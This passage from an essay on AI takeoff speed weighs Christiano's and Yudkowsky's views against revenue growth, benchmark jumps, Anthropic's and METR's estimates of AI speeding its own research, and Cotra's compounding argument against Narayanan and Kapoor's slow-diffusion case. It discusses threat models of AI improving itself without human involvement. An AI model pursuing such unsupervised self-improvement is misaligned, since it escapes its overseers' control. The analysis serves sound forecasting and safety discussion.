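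The leading companies are also close together, which favours Christiano's view. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all had models near the front, and Lifland thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than several years. But the public can compare only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz writes that public models alone could suggest one jump in early 2026 with little change in pace before or after, and that he sees the acceleration when he includes Anthropic's internal models. If companies keep their best models for their own research, one of them could pull ahead for months before outsiders noticed.

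The economy looks more like what Yudkowsky expected. World output has kept growing at about 3% a year, or less than 13% over four years, and AI's measured effects on it are still small. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of several leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Both can happen at once because an industry that makes up a thousandth of the world economy can grow tenfold in a year and add less than 1% to world output.

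Christiano predicted that economic output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year. Neither has happened, so his prediction hasn't failed. But it could fail soon if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, because no four-year doubling would have come first. By his definition that would be a fast takeoff, even if the last stage took a year and dozens of companies had seen it coming. It would still be too slow to be a hard takeoff as the singularitarians used the term, since they meant minutes to weeks.

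Sudden jumps on benchmarks are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than they look, though they are the observation people most often cite for it. Steady improvement on the steps of a task can produce a sudden jump in the score. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time on each step completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time.

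The jump may still matter, because a model that completes 82% of a company's research tasks is far more useful than one that completes 1%, whether or not some underlying quantity rose smoothly. Yudkowsky could fairly say that this is the kind of threshold he meant. But a benchmark can't show whether crossing it will lead to another improvement within days.

### When does the clock start?

The hard takeoff claim is still unsettled because it applies only once an AI can do AI research without people. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to write code and filter data, which companies have done for years, and "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

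Others disagree about whether the companies have already passed earlier points. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of progress. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed a separate early warning threshold, but that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

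The answer depends on when takeoff is said to begin. If it began when AI started to account for a large part of the acceleration, it has already lasted many months, and a hard takeoff in the early lists' sense is no longer possible. If it begins when AI can replace the whole research staff, it hasn't started, and neither METR's figure of tenfold a year nor Anthropic's doubling measures its speed.

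### A year or several decades

Cotra gives the clearest current argument that the remaining progress toward superintelligence could be fast. Software can improve without new chip factories, and a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. If AI has already made researchers ten times as productive, the next model should make them even more productive, and the one after that should arrive sooner. She writes that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds in the simplest way.

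Between October 2025 and October 2026 Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace. If the pace then doubled after every two years' worth of such progress, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following one three months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit before October 2027. This is the halving series from the 1990s with software in place of chips, and again nothing guarantees that each doubling will need only as much progress as the last. In Cotra's own model, doubling the pace of software progress again with the same computing power for experiments would take at least another fourfold increase in labour, and more as good ideas get harder to find.

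Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known recent case that the transformation will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. The later stages move only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, even Kurzweil's sixteen years from human-level AI to the singularity could be too short.

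Their argument is strong for hospitals and much weaker for an AI company. Anthropic doesn't need to redesign a factory before its researchers can use a new model, and Amodei proposed a waiting period because they would otherwise start using it immediately. To argue that progress inside the laboratory will take decades, a sceptic needs something more like Naam's evidence that models remain unreliable on real research, improve at it slowly, and depend on people for judgment that benchmarks don't measure.

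The two arguments lead to different predictions for the next year or two. If progress compounds as in Cotra's fast case, Anthropic's pace should rise from twice the old rate to at least four times within months, and the companies' own figures for messy research tasks should start to rise toward METR's. If experiments and judgment are the real limits, the pace could stay near twice the old rate even as the models write nearly all of the code. Cotra points out that even holding that pace would require AI to help researchers more each year, because the easy ideas would run out sooner.
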